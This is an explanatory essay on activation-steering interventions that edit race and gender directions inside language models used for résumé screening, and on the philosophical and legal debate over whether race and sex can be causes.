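# What It Means to Intervene on a Representation of Race or Gender Inside a Model

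## Race, gender and directions inside a model: the basic ideas

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how passages tend to continue. Employers now use these models to sort job applications, and researchers test them for bias by race and gender. One test changes the text the model receives, such as the name at the top of a résumé. Another keeps the text the same and changes the numbers the model computes while processing it, along a direction that researchers call "race" or "gender". Such an edit can reduce or expose a bias, but it is not obvious what the changed numbers represent.

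Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked several models whether job applicants should get an interview. They took real IT résumés and added names that suggested a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt warned the model against bias. With a plain prompt the warning worked, and the four open models tested, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect, showed gaps in recommendation rates of about two percentage points or less. When the prompt also described a real employer, using text from Meta's public careers page, the gaps widened again. Mistral Small 24B recommended Black candidates 11 percentage points more often than white ones. Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

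The researchers then edited the models. They had used a separate collection of invented scenarios to compute one direction that separates Black-coded from white-coded inputs, and another for gender. While a model processed a résumé, they reset its internal numbers along those directions to a neutral midpoint. This typically reduced the gaps to below one point and changed some of the decisions, even though the text of the résumés stayed the same.

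Karvonen and Marks may have changed the model's representation of race, or its representation of a mixture of things associated with a name in American text, such as income, region, schooling and stereotypes.

### Activations and directions

A model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer is a set of calculations that updates a token's list using the lists of the tokens before it, so in later layers, the list for the last token of a résumé can carry information about everything before it. The model uses that list to compute the probabilities of the next token, here "Yes" or "No".

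An activation is the list of numbers a model computes for one token at one layer. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) studied Gemma 2B Instruct, a small Google model. The model has 18 layers, and each activation contains 2,048 numbers. A résumé of 400 tokens therefore produces 7,200 activations, or nearly fifteen million numbers, none of which is labeled.

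Researchers picture an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. A direction is an arrow in that space. Just as "north-east" combines two coordinates on a map, a direction in Gemma can combine all 2,048, and a single number measures how far along it a point lies. To find a direction for race, a researcher collects two groups of texts that should differ only in race, called a contrast set. The researcher then averages the model's activations over each group. The difference between the two averages is the attribute direction.

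Race and gender might each lie along a straight line inside a model. This is an instance of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode concepts as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the hypothesis's appeal to a 2013 finding about the lists of numbers that represent single words. The step from "man" to "woman" was roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so adding one fixed "gender vector" to "king" gives a result close to "queen". The pattern is less consistent than this famous example suggests. One well-known set of these lists solved 75 percent of such analogies on one test and under 30 percent on a larger one.

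Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version looks false, since language models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute and of little use, because success with one concept in one model implies nothing about other concepts or models. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as "not one hypothesis but a family". Much of the research that uses directions assumes that the hypothesis holds for the concept being studied.

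Two examples from the survey are especially relevant to race and gender. In the first, researchers trained a model on records of the board game Othello and used a linear test to read the colour of each stone from the model's activations. The test was right 62 to 75 percent of the time. When they tested instead for whether a stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99 percent. The model did encode the board linearly, but by player rather than by colour. In the second example, two research teams each reported a linear representation of gender. One meant the change that turns "king" into "queen" and the other meant gender bias in sentences about, say, a nurse, so there is no reason to assume that they found the same thing.

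Some researchers acknowledge that they are simplifying. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, call gender "contested and multifaceted" but assume, to make their method workable, that a model may encode it in one dimension. They look for "conceptual gender", the gender a model infers from explicit signs such as pronouns or implicit ones such as stereotypes. By that definition, the direction should capture stereotypes too.

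### Interventions and counterfactuals

The language for describing such edits comes from the study of cause and effect, especially the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A causal model in his sense is a set of variables, each with a rule that sets its value from the values of others, perhaps with some randomness. An intervention, written do(A = a), replaces the rule for A with the fixed value a. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, describe how the change then spreads to whatever depends on A. *Causality, mediation and time* uses Pearl's word "surgery" for this operation, which cuts the arrow leading into a variable and leaves the other rules unchanged.

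Names show how intervening differs from observing. Among real applicants, a first name is correlated with neighbourhood, schooling and parents' income, so comparing callbacks for women called Lakisha and women called Emily also compares those differences. A researcher who assigns the names to résumés at random performs do(name = Lakisha) on some and do(name = Emily) on others. The name is then no longer correlated with anything else on the page, though a reader may still associate it with neighbourhood, schooling and parents' income.

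A counterfactual concerns a single case whose outcome has already happened. For example, an applicant named Lakisha did not get a call from an employer. Would she have got one if her name had been Emily? *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* uses Y(a) for the outcome an individual would have had under treatment a, whether or not they received it. With a human employer, only one of the two outcomes occurs, but a researcher can come closer to observing both with a model by running it twice on the same résumé, once under each name.

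Mossé and colleagues frame the counterfactual question about discrimination as whether someone would have been treated worse had their race, and only their race, been different. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly about sex in 2020, describing a test in which courts "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Philosophers and social scientists disagree about whether anyone can change race on its own, even in thought. The operation do(name = Emily) avoids this difficulty, which is a large part of the appeal of using names.

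### The résumé audit

Most later tests copy the experiment in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). In 2001 and 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious résumés. For most advertisements they sent four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly chose one of each pair to carry a Black-sounding name.

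They used Massachusetts birth certificates to pick first names that were far more common in one group than in the other, then asked people in public places in Chicago to guess the race of someone with each name. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but which many people did not identify as Black.

Résumés with white-sounding names drew callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, compared with 6.45 percent for those with Black-sounding names. The ratio is 1.50, so the result is usually summarized as 50 percent more callbacks for white-sounding names. By the study's estimate, a white-sounding name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience.

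The paper is not quite consistent about what the experiment manipulated. In one passage Bertrand and Mullainathan write that "race is randomly assigned to each resume". A few pages later, among the weaknesses, they write that they are "not assigning race but only race-specific names", and they concede in a footnote that the effects are technically about how names sound. The second description is accurate, and it allows a rival explanation, that employers may have taken the names as a sign of poverty and responded to that.

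They tested this with data on the share of babies with each name whose mothers had finished high school. If employers were reacting to social class, then among Black women's names, for example, those given by better-educated mothers should have received more callbacks, but they did not. About 70 percent of the mothers of girls called Kenya had finished high school, compared with 31 percent for Latonya, yet the two names had nearly the same callback rate, 8.7 and 9.1 percent. In all four groups, names given by better-educated mothers tended to receive slightly fewer callbacks, though none of the four correlations was statistically significant.

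This is decent evidence against a simple explanation based on class, but it compares names within a race. The names also differ in class between races. The average share of mothers with a high school education was 92 percent for the white women's names and 61 percent for the Black women's. An employer who associated all Black-sounding names with a lower class, without distinguishing between names like Kenya and Latonya, would have produced much the same results.

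Researchers now run the same kind of experiment on models, with different results. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, gave 29 models candidate profiles for 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions favoured Black candidates by about 9 percent, whereas in past experiments human employers gave equally qualified Black candidates 32 percent fewer positive responses. Part of this contrast could arise because Wang, Shen and Thaler stated race outright in the profiles, while Bertrand and Mullainathan only hinted at it with a name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested thirteen models and found that the old GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one that favoured white candidates and the only one that favoured men.

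### Three targets of an intervention

A researcher who reports having "changed race" may have changed a person's race, the cues in the text, or the model's encoding of race.

Résumé audits don't change anyone's race, because the applicants are made up. Lakisha Washington, for example, did not exist, so there was no person whose upbringing, appearance or treatment by others could have been different. Likewise, a researcher who replaces "he" with "she" in a made-up profile doesn't change anyone's gender.

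An audit changes a cue, which is anything in the input that lets a reader infer the attribute, such as a name, a pronoun, a dialect, a college or a stated label. Cues differ in how much they convey besides the attribute. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names over membership of a minority organisation because they thought membership would convey more than race. Karvonen and Marks used colleges in one test. They added an alumni group to anonymous résumés, either from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or from Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. They roughly matched the colleges for standing and region, but acknowledge that a college may also signal prestige, geography and academic focus.

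Editing activations changes what the model has computed from a cue, such as a name, but leaves the cue and the person unchanged. Nguyen and Tan took the part of one applicant's activation that they had identified with race and replaced it with the same part from another applicant's, so that the model would decide as if the name had signalled a different race. They counted the exchange as successful when it gave the same answer as swapping the names, which happened 74 to 85 percent of the time. But this agreement shows that the edit reproduces the effect of a name, so any doubt about what the name conveyed also applies to the edit.

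A changed decision also doesn't show which concept the edit affected. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) computed a direction for expertise from sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and their opposites, with no mention of race or gender. They then gave models a hiring task in the style of Bertrand and Mullainathan. Pushing Gemma-2-2B along the expertise direction raised its hiring rate from 49.6 to 74.6 percent, and pushing it the other way lowered the rate to 24.8 percent. If a "race" direction overlapped with the expertise direction, an edit along the "race" direction could change hiring decisions by changing apparent competence.

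### A coherent concept or a bundle

There are two broad answers to what a race or gender direction contains. The first is that the model has something like a single internal variable for race, which the direction picks out. Names, dialects and colleges all feed into this variable, and later computations use it. If so, a decision that changes when the direction is edited depended on race as the model represents it. A result from Karvonen and Marks fits this view well. Their race direction came from scenarios unrelated to colleges, yet editing it also shrank the gap between applicants with Howard or Morehouse on their résumés and those with Georgetown or Emory. They take this as a sign that the direction captures something more fundamental than any one cue.

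The other answer is that the direction is the average of every difference between the two groups of examples, intended or not, and that "race" is the researcher's label for it. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes how this can happen in image generation, where an "age" direction also carries gender if the examples of old age are mostly old men. Nguyen and Tan found that the race component they had identified under one prompt format could stop working under another, and concluded that a universal representation of race "remains elusive". If the direction does combine several differences, an edit that closes a racial gap may also have made the model less sensitive to class or prestige, and a changed decision is not enough to show that race was the cause.

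A single study can treat a direction both as a bundle of associations and as an isolated concept. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) computed a race direction from texts in African American and mainstream white English and used it to steer models acting as judges in a simulated trial. Steering towards "black" raised conviction rates in all four models, steeply in one built for legal work and only slightly in another. They want their directions to capture both explicit markers of a group and the stereotypes a model has learned about it, which sounds like a bundle. They also argue that their method isolates the concept, because steering along a gender direction in a credit-scoring task barely changed how much weight the models gave to factors such as credit history and savings. That check covers only the listed facts about a loan applicant,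 not stereotypes about women or men. They leave "unpacking the concept encoded in the steering vector" for future work.

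## Whether race and sex can be causes

When researchers edit a model's encoding of race to see how its decisions change, they treat race as a possible cause of those decisions. Courts do the same when they ask whether an employer rejected someone because of her race. This seems to conflict with a well-known principle in statistics. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, wrote that "causes are only those things that could, in principle, be treatments in experiments", and he thought that race and sex could not be. He and Donald Rubin summarized the principle as "no causation without manipulation". Most later writers on what a résumé audit manipulates have tried either to satisfy this principle or to refute it.

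### No causation without manipulation

The argument starts from the definition of a causal effect. Suppose a teacher can coach a student for an exam (the treatment, t) or leave her alone (the control, c). The effect of coaching is the difference between her two potential scores, Y(t) − Y(c). Nobody can observe both, which Holland calls the fundamental problem of causal inference, so experimenters compare averages across randomly assigned groups. But the definition only makes sense if the student could have been either coached or left alone, so that both scores exist even though one is never observed.

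Holland thinks race and sex fail at this earlier step. He calls them attributes, meaning properties a person has rather than things that happen to her. A researcher can average the exam scores of women and of men. But Holland thinks a particular woman's score as a man is undefined, not just unobserved, because an attribute can change only if the person changes too and ceases to be "the same unit".

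He compares three explanations of a good exam result. "She did well because her teacher coached her" is a causal claim, since it implies that she would have done worse without the coaching. "She did well because she is a woman" means only that women outscored men. He finds "She did well because she studied" harder to classify, because an experimenter could stop someone from studying but could not easily make her study.

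Under the rule, the experiment only has to be possible "in principle." No ethics board would let researchers assign people to smoke, but anyone can describe the experiment, so smoking qualifies as a cause. The line between attributes and causes can still be hard to draw. Holland recalls that the statistician R. A. Fisher once suggested that smoking might only be a mark of genetic differences between smokers and other people. One critic replied that people who quit had less lung cancer than those who kept smoking, which made smoking look more like a treatment and less like a trait.

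The rule also excludes things that most people would call causes. Holland denies that a child's achievement in primary school can cause her choice of secondary school, because he finds it hard to see how achievement could be a treatment. Marcellesi (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, objects that a child's marks help determine which schools will admit her. A definition of "cause" that leaves out school marks is probably too narrow, which makes its exclusion of race weaker evidence that race is not a cause.

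### Impossible changes and unspecified changes

Marcellesi also doubts that race fails the test. He imagines scientists who randomly assign genes and surroundings to embryos 30 days after conception, using genetic engineering and swapping embryos between mothers. The experiment would be immoral and is beyond present technology, but the rule doesn't exclude it for either reason. If a person's race depends on biology and environment, the scientists would be assigning race at random. He concedes that this would not work for anyone who defines race by descent, since moving an embryo does not give it new biological parents. In any case, he would drop the requirement that an experiment be possible and ask only that the person could have been of a different race.

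Even if the embryo experiment is coherent, it answers the wrong question. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that someone who was turned down for a job last week is not asking whether she would have got it after living her whole life as a different race. In that life she would probably never have applied.

He thinks the problem is that "changing a person's race" could mean too many different things. A researcher might alter someone's appearance, how other people see them in one setting, or whether they live in a society with racial disparities. These are different experiments and could give different answers. Total cholesterol presents a similar problem. Two diets can raise it by the same amount, one by raising LDL and the other by raising HDL, with different results for the heart, so "the effect of raising cholesterol"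 has no single value.

The two obstacles need different remedies. If a change is well defined but impractical, such as making people smoke, researchers can look for natural situations that mimic it. No amount of data will help with a poorly defined change until researchers specify which change they mean. Weinberger notes that they must then argue that this change is a fair test of discrimination.

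### The perceived attribute

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, define the treatment as the decision-maker's perception of a person's race or sex, rather than the person's actual race or sex. Rubin helped coin the motto "no causation without manipulation", and the proposal is consistent with it, since an experimenter who cannot change an applicant's race can still change what an employer believes about it.

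The proposal also fixes a timing problem. If the treatment is race itself, it begins at conception, and nearly everything else about an applicant, including her schooling, comes later and may be one of its effects. A researcher who compares only equally educated applicants then removes part of the effect they set out to measure, a mistake called post-treatment bias. If the treatment is the employer's perception of her race, it begins after her schooling, so the researcher can safely hold schooling fixed.

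The drawback is that the study leaves out everything before that moment. In *Timing Is Everything*, a 2007 blog post, Greiner admits that the approach works well only for someone willing to excuse the decision-maker from responsibility for what came earlier. US law often excuses employers in this way, since they are not usually held responsible for the discrimination that gave an applicant a worse education. His counterexample is a university that might spend less on women's teams because its female students show less interest in sport. Earlier stereotyping probably shaped that interest, and if the university has a duty to counteract the stereotypes, a study should not take the women's preferences as given.

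Marcellesi's more basic objection is that racial discrimination makes no sense unless race itself is a cause. He imagines an employer who pays members of group A 30 percent less than members of group B for the same job, though the workers are otherwise alike. The natural explanation is that a worker earns less because she is an A and the employer thinks that work by As is worth less. On the perception view, the employer's perception of her as an A lowers her pay. But if race causes nothing, something else must cause the perception, presumably a feature correlated with race, such as skin colour. The employer is then discriminating by skin colour, and will underpay some Bs and fail to underpay some As.

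This argument proves less than he wants, because an employer who uses skin colour as a guide to race is still acting on a belief about race, even if a few guesses are wrong. But it does expose a gap in the perception view, which does not explain how perceptions of race depend on the people perceived. That view also raises the question of whose perception counts, which seems irrelevant in an audit. Weinberger observes that nobody needs to know how many people sat on the hiring committee to see that it favoured white-sounding names.

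### The bundle of sticks

Another way to define the treatment clearly is to divide race into its elements. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, argue that researchers should study these elements, some of which they can vary, instead of treating race as one fixed characteristic. Wasow (2015), in *Race as a ‘Bundle of Sticks’ featured on Vox*, quotes Vox's examples, which include skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status. Researchers can expose people to a racial cue, or compare members of one group who differ in a single element. Many of these elements are fixed only after conception or can change throughout life, which eases the problem of timing.

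In practice, the elements of race can be separated. *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, a set of lecture slides by Wasow and Sen (2025), cites research on Latin America and the Caribbean. In Haiti, where most people identify as Black, skin tone accounts for more of the economic differences between people than racial category does. In Guatemala, category plays a larger role, a contrast that a single "race" variable would hide.

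The account covers the effects of single elements, such as a name or a skin tone, but it gives no rule for adding them up or for deciding which ones belong in the bundle. Weinberger thinks it cannot even explain the design of a résumé audit. Replacing Emily with Anne changes the applicant's name just as replacing Emily with Lakisha does, but only the second tests for racial discrimination, because employers infer different things about race from the names Emily and Lakisha. He concludes that the name is a proxy for race, distinct from race itself.

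### Signals of race

Weinberger's own account makes that relation explicit. It has three variables: a category C, such as race, a signal S, such as a name, and an outcome Y, such as a callback. People in different groups must tend to have different values of S. The experimenter changes S to the value it would probably have had if C had been different, and checks whether Y changes. The applicant's race stays the same, but the employer doesn't know about the experiment and treats the name as evidence of race, which it usually is.

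He compares this to the art market. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original to test whether authenticity raises a painting's price, but a researcher could list a genuine painting as a forgery and see what buyers offer. This changes only the listing, but the result is still informative about authenticity because buyers care about the listing only as evidence of whether the painting is real.

On this view, the experimenter can use any signal that carries the relevant information, or block one. In a 2006 study, Grogger and Ridgeway compared the racial disparity in police traffic stops by day and by night, assuming that officers cannot make out a driver's race in the dark. Darkness blocked the signal without making any driver appear to be of a different race.

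The method needs a short list of signals, and sometimes there isn't one. In 2017 a group of academics staged excerpts from the 2016 debates between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump with the sexes reversed and the actors copying every word and gesture. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than they had liked the original, and wondered why he smiled so much. This doesn't show that sexism had not hurt her, because people read a smile differently on a man. Perhaps the actor should have smiled less, but then his other gestures would need adjusting too. As the list grows, it becomes hard to say what changing only Clinton's gender would mean. A résumé contains far fewer signals, which is why audits work as well as they do. Weinberger also admits that his account cannot separate race from class, since the choice of signal already presupposes some way of telling them apart.

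He takes no position on whether something nobody could manipulate can be a cause, and he asks when causal reasoning about race is useful instead of whether race is a cause. Mossé and colleagues also describe the philosopher Tolbert as agnostic about whether race is a cause. They treat agnosticism, like Holland's scepticism, as a rejection of the idea of discrimination that audits and American courts rely on. This is a little unfair to agnostics, who can accept every number in an audit and decline only to call the gap between races an effect of race. Marcellesi cannot be agnostic, because he thinks the gap has no good explanation unless race is a cause.

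### One résumé, several treatments

Suppose some employers receive a résumé headed "Jamal Jones", others receive the same résumé headed "Greg Jones", and Jamal gets fewer callbacks. People disagree about what the experimenter did, even when they agree on the size of the gap.

| View | The treatment | When it begins | What the gap measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No causation without manipulation | A different name on the page | When the employer receives the résumé | The effect of the name |
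| Perceived attribute | A different belief about the applicant's race | When the employer forms that belief | The effect of perceived race |
| Bundle of sticks | A change in one element of race | When the researcher prints the name | The effect of that element |
| Signal | The name the applicant would probably have had if he were white | No exact moment, as long as the employer gets the signal | The effect of race, by way of the name |

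For Marcellesi the cause of real interest is Jamal's race, which the experimenter never touches.

These views disagree about what happens when an employer does not associate "Jamal" with any race. Bertrand and Mullainathan dropped the names Maurice and Jerome because of this risk. On the perception view, the employer never received the treatment, so treating both applicants alike is no evidence of fairness. On the bundle view, the employer did receive the treatment, because the name changed. On the signal view, the researcher sent a signal that the employer could not read.

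Suppose that the real Jamal Jones is white, and an employer rejects him believing he is Black. On the perception view, Jones has received the full treatment. Weinberger builds his model around accurate perceptions, and accepts that Jones might not count as a victim of racial discrimination under that model. He regards such mistakes as marginal to what studies of discrimination investigate.

The hardest case is an employer who reads "Jamal", assumes that the applicant grew up poor, and rejects him for that. Class is one of the sticks on the Vox list, but the researcher changed only the name and kept every stated fact about class the same. Whether the employer acted on perceived race depends on whether a guess about poverty is part of perceiving someone as Black.

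### From an employer's perception to a model's activations

Of these accounts, the perception view best fits an edit to a model. The edit leaves the applicant and the page unchanged and alters something in the decision-maker after it has processed the name and before it answers. The researcher has an advantage over an experimenter working with people, who has to supply a cue and hope that the employer forms the intended belief. The researcher can also set the timing exactly by choosing the layer. But the limitation that Greiner admits still applies, because an edit at the tenth layer takes as given whatever the first nine layers have already done with the name.

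Swapping the name in the prompt fits the signal view better. Nguyen and Tan treated the name swap as the standard for judging their edit, but the two procedures change different things. Swapping the name changes everything the model infers from it, while an edit changes only the part of the activation that the researcher has singled out. That part may contain less than the name conveys or more than a racial classification.

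In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) raise a similar problem about people. They imagine an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches. She shows people a woman who mutters and waves a stick, sometimes with a pointy hat and warts and sometimes without. With the hat, people see a witch casting a spell with a wand. Without it, they see a woman talking to herself and moving a branch. The hat adds the label "witch" and also changes what people see the woman doing and holding.

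They argue that perceiving race works like this too. They cite studies in which Black-sounding names prompted beliefs about class and criminal records, and one in which people were more likely to see a push as violent when the person pushing was Black. To isolate the effect of perceived race, a researcher therefore has to decide which of these beliefs are part of the perception. If beliefs about poverty are part of it, controlling for them removes some of the treatment, and if they aren't, failing to control for them confounds the result.

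Researchers face the same decision with a model, although the evidence from people does not settle what a model infers. Suppose that "Jamal" leads a model to represent a likely race and a likely income, and that both lie partly along the direction a researcher has labelled "race". Moving the activation towards "Greg" then changes both. Two researchers could agree on every measurement while one calls this an edit to perceived race and the other calls it an edit to race and class together. *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research* urges economists to measure the "first stage" of discrimination, in which people infer someone's race from what they can observe. For a model, that would mean checking which other inferences about Jamal change with the edit before counting how many hiring decisions change.

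## Whether race and sex can be separated from their social features

If race is only ancestry and appearance, an employer's guess that Jamal is poor is a separate belief that tends to accompany the belief that he is Black. But if being Black in America partly means having a certain social position, the guess is already about his race. Several philosophers and legal scholars hold something like the second view, and some of them conclude that nobody can isolate the effect of race or sex, even in principle. They object that race can't be separated from its social features, which is different from Holland's objection that nobody could change a person's race.

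### Causes and constituents

Marques (2017), in *The Relevance of Causal Social Construction*, follows the philosopher Sally Haslanger in distinguishing at least two meanings of "socially constructed." One is causal construction, in which social factors help produce the features that put something in a category. For example, some feminists argue that a long history of norms about food and exercise produced differences in height between women and men. Height is still a physical property that a person would keep on a desert island.

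In constitutive construction, social facts are part of the definition of the category. Being a husband, for example, consists in being married. The marriage doesn't cause a man to be a husband in the way that a poor diet causes someone to be short. If a country abolished marriage, it would have no more husbands, although the men would be physically the same. Marques adds that every such category also has social causes, since something has to explain why a society has husbands and not some other arrangement. An experiment can't separate a category from the social facts that define it, as it could separate a cause from its effect.

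Theories of race differ in a similar way. Mossé and colleagues call a theory "thin" if it holds that a person's race consists only of appearance and ancestry, and that society made certain differences in these important. "Thick" theories add social facts. One includes a person's position with respect to jobs, insurance and housing. Another lists seven criteria, including culture, experience and how the public sees the person's ancestry.

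Mossé and colleagues argue that a feature can help make up someone's race without being enough to change it, so a thick theory need not imply that people can change race by enrolling at Howard University. They also think that thin theories cannot easily describe people who passed as members of another race. This point is weaker than it looks, because a thin theorist can say that other people were wrong about their race.

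### The modularity objection

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that the usual causal models cannot accommodate a thick view. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A causal model can isolate an effect of sex only if the model is modular.
2. A modular model treats sex as a trait that exists apart from its social effects.
3. Many of those "effects" are part of what sex is as a social status.
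4. So no intervention in such a model isolates the effect of sex.

Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44 percent of the men who applied and 35 percent of the women. Within departments the gap vanished, because women applied more often to departments with few places for the number of applicants. Pearl represents the case with three variables, sex (S), department (D) and admission (A), and two equations:

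D = f(S)

A = g(S, D)

Sex affects admission directly, through g, and indirectly, through the choice of department. Pearl proposes to treat the direct effect as intentional discrimination. To measure it, a researcher imagines sending every applicant to the mathematics department, do(D = mathematics), and compares the admission rate when everyone reports being male with the rate when everyone reports being female.

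This calculation assumes modularity, meaning that a researcher can change one mechanism without changing the others. Fixing the department replaces the first equation and must leave the second intact. If sending equal numbers of women and men to mathematics changed how admissions committees responded to sex, g would change, and the result would no longer describe Berkeley.

S must also stand for something in the equations. Since department choice appears as an effect of sex, sex must be the same thing whether or not it affects department choice. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call this supposed trait "sex-on-its-own". They take it to be a bodily feature of individuals, and its meaning would have to stay the same even if its social consequences changed.

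They deny that sex is like this, and argue first from religion. Suppose a diagram has separate variables for being Catholic, attending Sunday Mass and believing that the Pope is infallible. An individual Catholic may reject the Pope and skip Mass. But if all Catholics gave up Sunday Mass for Saturday services at a synagogue, Catholicism would become a different religion. In a modular model, only one variable would change, and "Catholic" would keep its meaning and its other effects. They think that sex is similar, and that the association of mathematics with men is part of what being a man or a woman means in our society. A researcher who removes the association has changed the thing under study, much as a water molecule that loses a hydrogen atom is no longer water.

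To support this view of sex, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine an admissions officer who rejects applicants with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is unfair, but not the kind of wrong that discrimination law addresses, since earlobes have no social meaning. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would start to resemble sex discrimination. They conclude that the law must be concerned with a social status and not a bodily trait.

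The earlobe case is more persuasive about why sex discrimination is a special kind of wrong than about what sex is. A lock makes a key useful without being part of the key, and the social pattern around a trait could likewise make the trait's effects worth measuring without being part of the trait.

Changing a society is also different from changing a single case. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a researcher can describe a Catholic who skips Mass to a decision-maker and record the response. A résumé audit likewise varies individual cases, and a few thousand made-up applicants barely affect the social meaning of names. The objection is therefore strongest against predictions about a society in which women and men apply to mathematics equally often.

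### Identical credentials, different meanings

An earlier version of the argument, in Kohler-Hausmann's *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), does apply to single cases. She points out that a treatment effect requires two units identical except for the treatment. She doubts that an audit can supply them, because a racial cue changes what the rest of the résumé means.

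An employer may read the same high school diploma differently when the applicant's name suggests a different race, because segregation and state neglect have left large average differences in quality between schools in Black and white neighbourhoods. The researcher could give the Black applicant a diploma from a well-known, mostly white school, but the employer might then suspect that he benefited from affirmative action. Diplomas from an integrated school are another option, but such schools are rare in many cities, and test scores reflect the same unequal schooling. Every solution requires the researcher to know how race works in that place and to judge which applicants deserve equal treatment.

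If a researcher canceled all these differences, only physical markers would remain, without their social meaning. Kohler-Hausmann calls this remainder "solid state race" and thinks disliking it would be like disliking freckles. She compares searching for it to measuring how being Germany rather than Uruguay affects a nation state. Once the researcher has removed history, institutions, language and culture, nothing remains that could be called German.

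She still accepts audits as evidence of discrimination. Her title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up and a shopkeeper gives him a free newspaper. She grants that the shopkeeper would have charged him without the make-up, but thinks this fact alone does not make the gift discriminatory. Viewers recognize discrimination because they know what "Black" and "white" mean in the United States and think both customers should get the same treatment. On her account, an act is discriminatory if it acts on or reproduces some aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable way.

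In later work, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) accept a causal definition of discrimination for the sake of argument. They object to the common practice of equating the effect of race with the effect of perceiving it, and then equating both with "disparate treatment", the legal term for treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. This practice matters because a study that relies on it can establish or discredit a claim in court. As with the witch's hat, perceiving race may also change how an employer sees the diploma.

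### What to hold fixed

*Bostock v. Clayton County*, the 2020 Supreme Court ruling that told judges to "change one thing at a time", shows the same difficulty in a real dispute. Employers had fired workers for being gay or transgender, and the Court had to decide whether this was discrimination because of sex. *What Taylor Swift and Beyoncé Teach Us About Sex and Causes* (Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman) recounts an example from the oral argument. A man and a woman each tell their boss that they married a man called Bill at the weekend. The boss fires the man and gives the woman a few days off.

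The workers' lawyer said that changing the employee's sex had changed the outcome. The employers replied that a man who marries a man should be compared with a woman who marries a woman, whom they would also have fired. Both sides claimed to change only sex, but the workers held attraction to men fixed while the employers held attraction to one's own sex fixed. Dembroff and colleagues argue that no causal test can determine which comparison is correct. If someone's sex changes but their attraction to men does not, that attraction goes from breaking a social expectation to meeting it, or the reverse.

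Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann (2022), in *Supreme Confusion About Causality at the Supreme Court*, suggest reversing the order of the legal questions. A court would first decide whether the employer's action or policy was discriminatory. They would count it as discriminatory if it acted on or reinforced harmful social meanings attached to a status, such as stereotypes of women, or the subordinate position typical of that status. The court would then ask whether the worker would have kept the job without that action or policy. Courts already reason this way about negligence when they ask whether the injury would have happened without the breach of duty.

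This proposal keeps causation but treats the employer's action, rather than the worker's sex, as the cause. It depends mostly on a theory of what employers owe people, which Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann do not claim to provide in full.

### Race as an abstraction

Mossé and colleagues accept that race may consist partly of social facts but deny that this rules out a causal model. They think that the critics, and most defenders of causal models, assume that all the relevant variables must go into one model at one level of detail, and they drop this "single-level assumption".

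Their example is a bird trained to peck at anything red. A detailed model has one variable for the exact shade the bird sees (crimson, scarlet, cyan or turquoise) and another for whether it pecks. A coarser model replaces the shades with red and blue. An alignment, written τ, translates values in the detailed model into values in the coarser one:

τ(crimson) = τ(scarlet) = red

τ(cyan) = τ(turquoise) = blue

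Any such function counts as an alignment, even a useless one, so Mossé and colleagues add a condition called causal consistency. A researcher could change a crimson card to a cyan one, see that the bird stops pecking, and translate that result into the coarser model. Or she could first translate the change itself, from crimson-to-cyan into red-to-blue, and work out its effect in the coarser model. The alignment is causally consistent if both methods always give the same result, and the coarser model is then an abstraction of the detailed one. If the bird pecked at crimson but ignored scarlet, the condition would fail because "red" would have no single effect.

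A model that included both shade and colour would not be modular, because nobody can turn a card from red to blue and keep it crimson. The critics found the same problem with sex and its social features. But this is no reason to doubt that the card's redness makes the bird peck. Redness and crimson are the same property at two levels of detail, so a change in one should bring a change in the other. Modularity has to hold within each model, but it doesn't have to hold between a model of shade and a model of colour.

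For race, the detailed model includes features such as a person's appearance, ancestry, name, education and work history. The alignment maps these features to a race and ignores irrelevant ones, such as age. Intervening on race means changing the detailed features so that the alignment gives a different race. The alignment would contain the rule for combining elements that Sen and Wasow's bundle of sticks lacked.

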